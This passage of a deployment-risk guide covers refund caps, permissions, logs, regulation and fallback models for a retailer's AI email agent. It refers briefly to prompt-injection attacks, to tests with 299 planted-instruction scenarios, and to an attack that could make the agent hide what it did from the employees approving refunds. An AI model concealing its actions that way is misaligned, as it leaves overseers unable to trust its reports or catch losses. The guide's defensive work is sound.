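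An attacker with many accounts could get around the per-customer limit, so the retailer also needs a daily limit for the whole agent. If the agent normally issues 100 refunds a day, averaging $30, a daily limit of $4,500 leaves room for a busy day and stops a large attack at that amount. The software should also refund only the card that paid for the order, and never more than the customer paid. An attacker then has to buy something first and can get back only that money.

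Limiting attempts also helps. If the retailer passes any conversation to an employee after 20 messages, the persistent attacker's expected successes in that conversation fall from 2 to 0.2, and the employee reads the messages.

All these limits inconvenience some honest customers. If a tenth of the 3,000 monthly refunds exceed $50 and an employee spends three minutes on each of those, the cap adds 15 hours of work a month. The retailer should compare this with the losses the cap prevents before lowering it further.

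### Approval, permissions and logs

An employee who approves a large refund should see the order, the delivery date and the refund rule directly from the retailer's database. The agent's summary is not enough, because an attack like those in the Gray Swan competition could also make the agent hide what it did.

Money limits do not help with personal data, because the retailer cannot take back a home address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. Narrow permissions work better, with software that identifies the sender from a verified account and gives the agent only that person's orders. The model then cannot reveal another customer's address, however cleverly someone asks, because it never receives the address. If the agent could search the whole customer database, the retailer would rely entirely on the model's resistance to attack.

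The retailer can also make actions easier to reverse. If it holds each automatic refund for 24 hours, staff have time to cancel a suspicious batch. To find one, they need logs that show the incoming email, each tool call, the model that answered, and who approved the payment. Logs also help staff find other refunds that the same attacker obtained, although they do not prevent the first loss.

A good rule is to keep the model away from any task where a mistake could do serious harm that nobody could reverse and no software limit would contain. The retailer might like the agent to change account passwords and delivery addresses by email, but one mistake could give a thief control of an account, and no refund cap would limit the damage. The same rule applies to advising a parent whose child was injured by a product. The retailer can still let the agent recognise such emails and pass them to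 staff.

### What US regulators expect of banks

In their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, American bank regulators recognise that a supplier may refuse to share information. A bank should then record what it could not find out and understand the resulting risk. It should also look for other information, add controls or monitoring, or consider another supplier, and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. A retailer has no duty to follow this guidance, but could sensibly adopt the same procedure.

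The agencies proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance on September 11, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that it would let a bank decide that other factors make up for information a supplier cannot share. It would also drop the detailed lists of considerations for contract negotiations and monitoring. The agencies present this as a move away from box-ticking, and dropping the lists may well direct attention to the largest risks. But a bank would find it harder to tell a reluctant provider that regulators expect a particular clause. Neither text is binding, and a bank stays liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated activities on its behalf. The 2023 guidance remains in place until the agencies finish the new text. They are accepting comments until December 16, 2026, according to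 Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Separate guidance covers models that banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 version on April 17 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but still recommends that the bank validate the product, monitor it and compare its results with actual outcomes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limits on use or closer monitoring.

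SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which a footnote describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's email agent would therefore fall outside it, although under the same footnote the bank's ordinary risk management should determine suitable controls for such tools. The exclusion leaves banks without detailed model guidance for products whose workings they can rarely inspect. Banks are still supervised, and PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June.

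In November the OCC published a framework for its examiners that is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the model is. In its example, a simple agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, the retailer could lower its risk more by removing the refund tool than by buying a better model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it does show them what examiners may ask.

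### Articles 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's duties are binding, but they cover only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. They probably don't cover an agent that answers customers and refunds shoe purchases.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. These duties apply even if the provider refuses to answer the deployer's questions.

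Article 25 can turn a user into a provider. Suppose the retailer adapts its email agent to rank job applications. This new purpose makes the system high-risk, so the retailer takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and an assessment of conformity before use. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such clause, so the retailer would have to negotiate one. If the model's supplier refused, the retailer should not use the agent this way, because it might not be able to show that the system complies.

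The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 will still be in force on both dates, so a company planning to sign one should ask for the written agreement now.

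### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on July 1, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A deployer that had carefully chosen one of these models, pinned the snapshot and tested it thoroughly would still have lost access for 19 days.

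Anthropic's terms give customers little protection if the law prohibits Anthropic from providing a service. The company can suspend access or end the agreement immediately, and it owes nothing for losses from a suspension. Neither side is liable for failures caused by events beyond its control. A large buyer might negotiate a refund of prepaid fees, but no contract could have required Anthropic to break the law.

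At the email agent's usual volume, almost 32,000 messages would have arrived in those 19 days. At five minutes each, employees would have needed about 2,600 hours to answer them. The retailer therefore needs a second model that it has already tested. The quickest choice in June would have been an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover, such as Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 did much worse than newer Claude models in Anthropic's coding tests, so switching to it in a hurry might have restored service but made the agent easier to trick.

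A model from another provider protects against more kinds of failure, including a dispute with the first provider or a long outage, but it takes more work because system prompts and tools often need adapting. A downloaded open-weight model is harder to withdraw, but the retailer or its host has to run it. Since a single legal order could affect several American providers, a company that cannot tolerate any interruption may want a downloaded model as a last resort.

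Running 299 attack scenarios on the substitute would cost about $2 in usage at the price Cartagena and Teixeira paid, and most of the total cost would be staff time. The retailer should repeat the tests whenever it changes its prompt or tools, and occasionally send the substitute a small share of live email to check that the connection works. The refund limits should apply to both models. If the substitute does worse in the tests, the retailer can require an employee to approve every refund while it is in use.

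Banks face the same problem on a larger scale. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, argues in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that banks and regulators need to understand what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, has an outage or becomes difficult to replace.

### The decision record

The retailer should write its decision on one page that a new manager could understand. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests including what the system may and may not do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. The page should also show which claims the retailer confirmed and which it accepted on trust. The example below shows what the page might look like for the email agent, with some details invented.

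| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use and owner | Answer customer email and issue small refunds; head of customer service |
| Excluded uses | Password and address changes, injury reports, job applications |
| Model and settings | Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's API, extended thinking on, system prompt version 14 |
| Confirmed by testing | No successes in 299 independent planted-instruction attacks, which supports a rate under 1% at 95% confidence |
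| Accepted on trust | Probes on API traffic: asked Anthropic on December 1, no answer yet; assumed absent |
| Promises obtained | Published terms only; written permission to test |
| Limits | $50 per refund, $100 per customer in 30 days, $4,500 a day in total; refunds only to the original card |
| Data access | The verified sender's own orders |
| Substitute | A second provider's model, tested on November 20; staff approve all refunds while it is in use |
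| Remaining risk | Up to $4,500 on a bad day, plus occasional wrong answers about returns; accepted by the finance director |
| Next review | March 2027, or earlier if one of the events below occurs |

The entry on the probes shows how to record an unanswered question. The retailer assumes the protection is missing and sets its limits accordingly. If Anthropic later confirms the probes are on, the retailer has some extra safety but no reason to raise the cap until it tests again.

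A model or its safeguards can change the day after a scheduled review, so the deployer should also reopen the decision when any of the following events occurs.

| Event | What to do again |
|---|---|
| A new model, setting, system prompt or tool | The full set of tests on the application |
| An unexplained alarm from the weekly or monthly checks | The refund tests, with staff approving refunds until they pass |
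| A corrected or updated system card | The comparison with other models, and any limit that relied on the old figure |
| A successful attack or a disclosure of personal data | The tests for that weakness, and the agent's permissions |
| New contract terms or a retirement notice | The contract entries and the date for moving to another model |
| A suspension, a long outage or a legal order against the provider | The switch to the substitute, then its tests |
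| A new use for the agent, or a much larger volume of email | The list of possible harms, the refund limits and the agent's legal classification |
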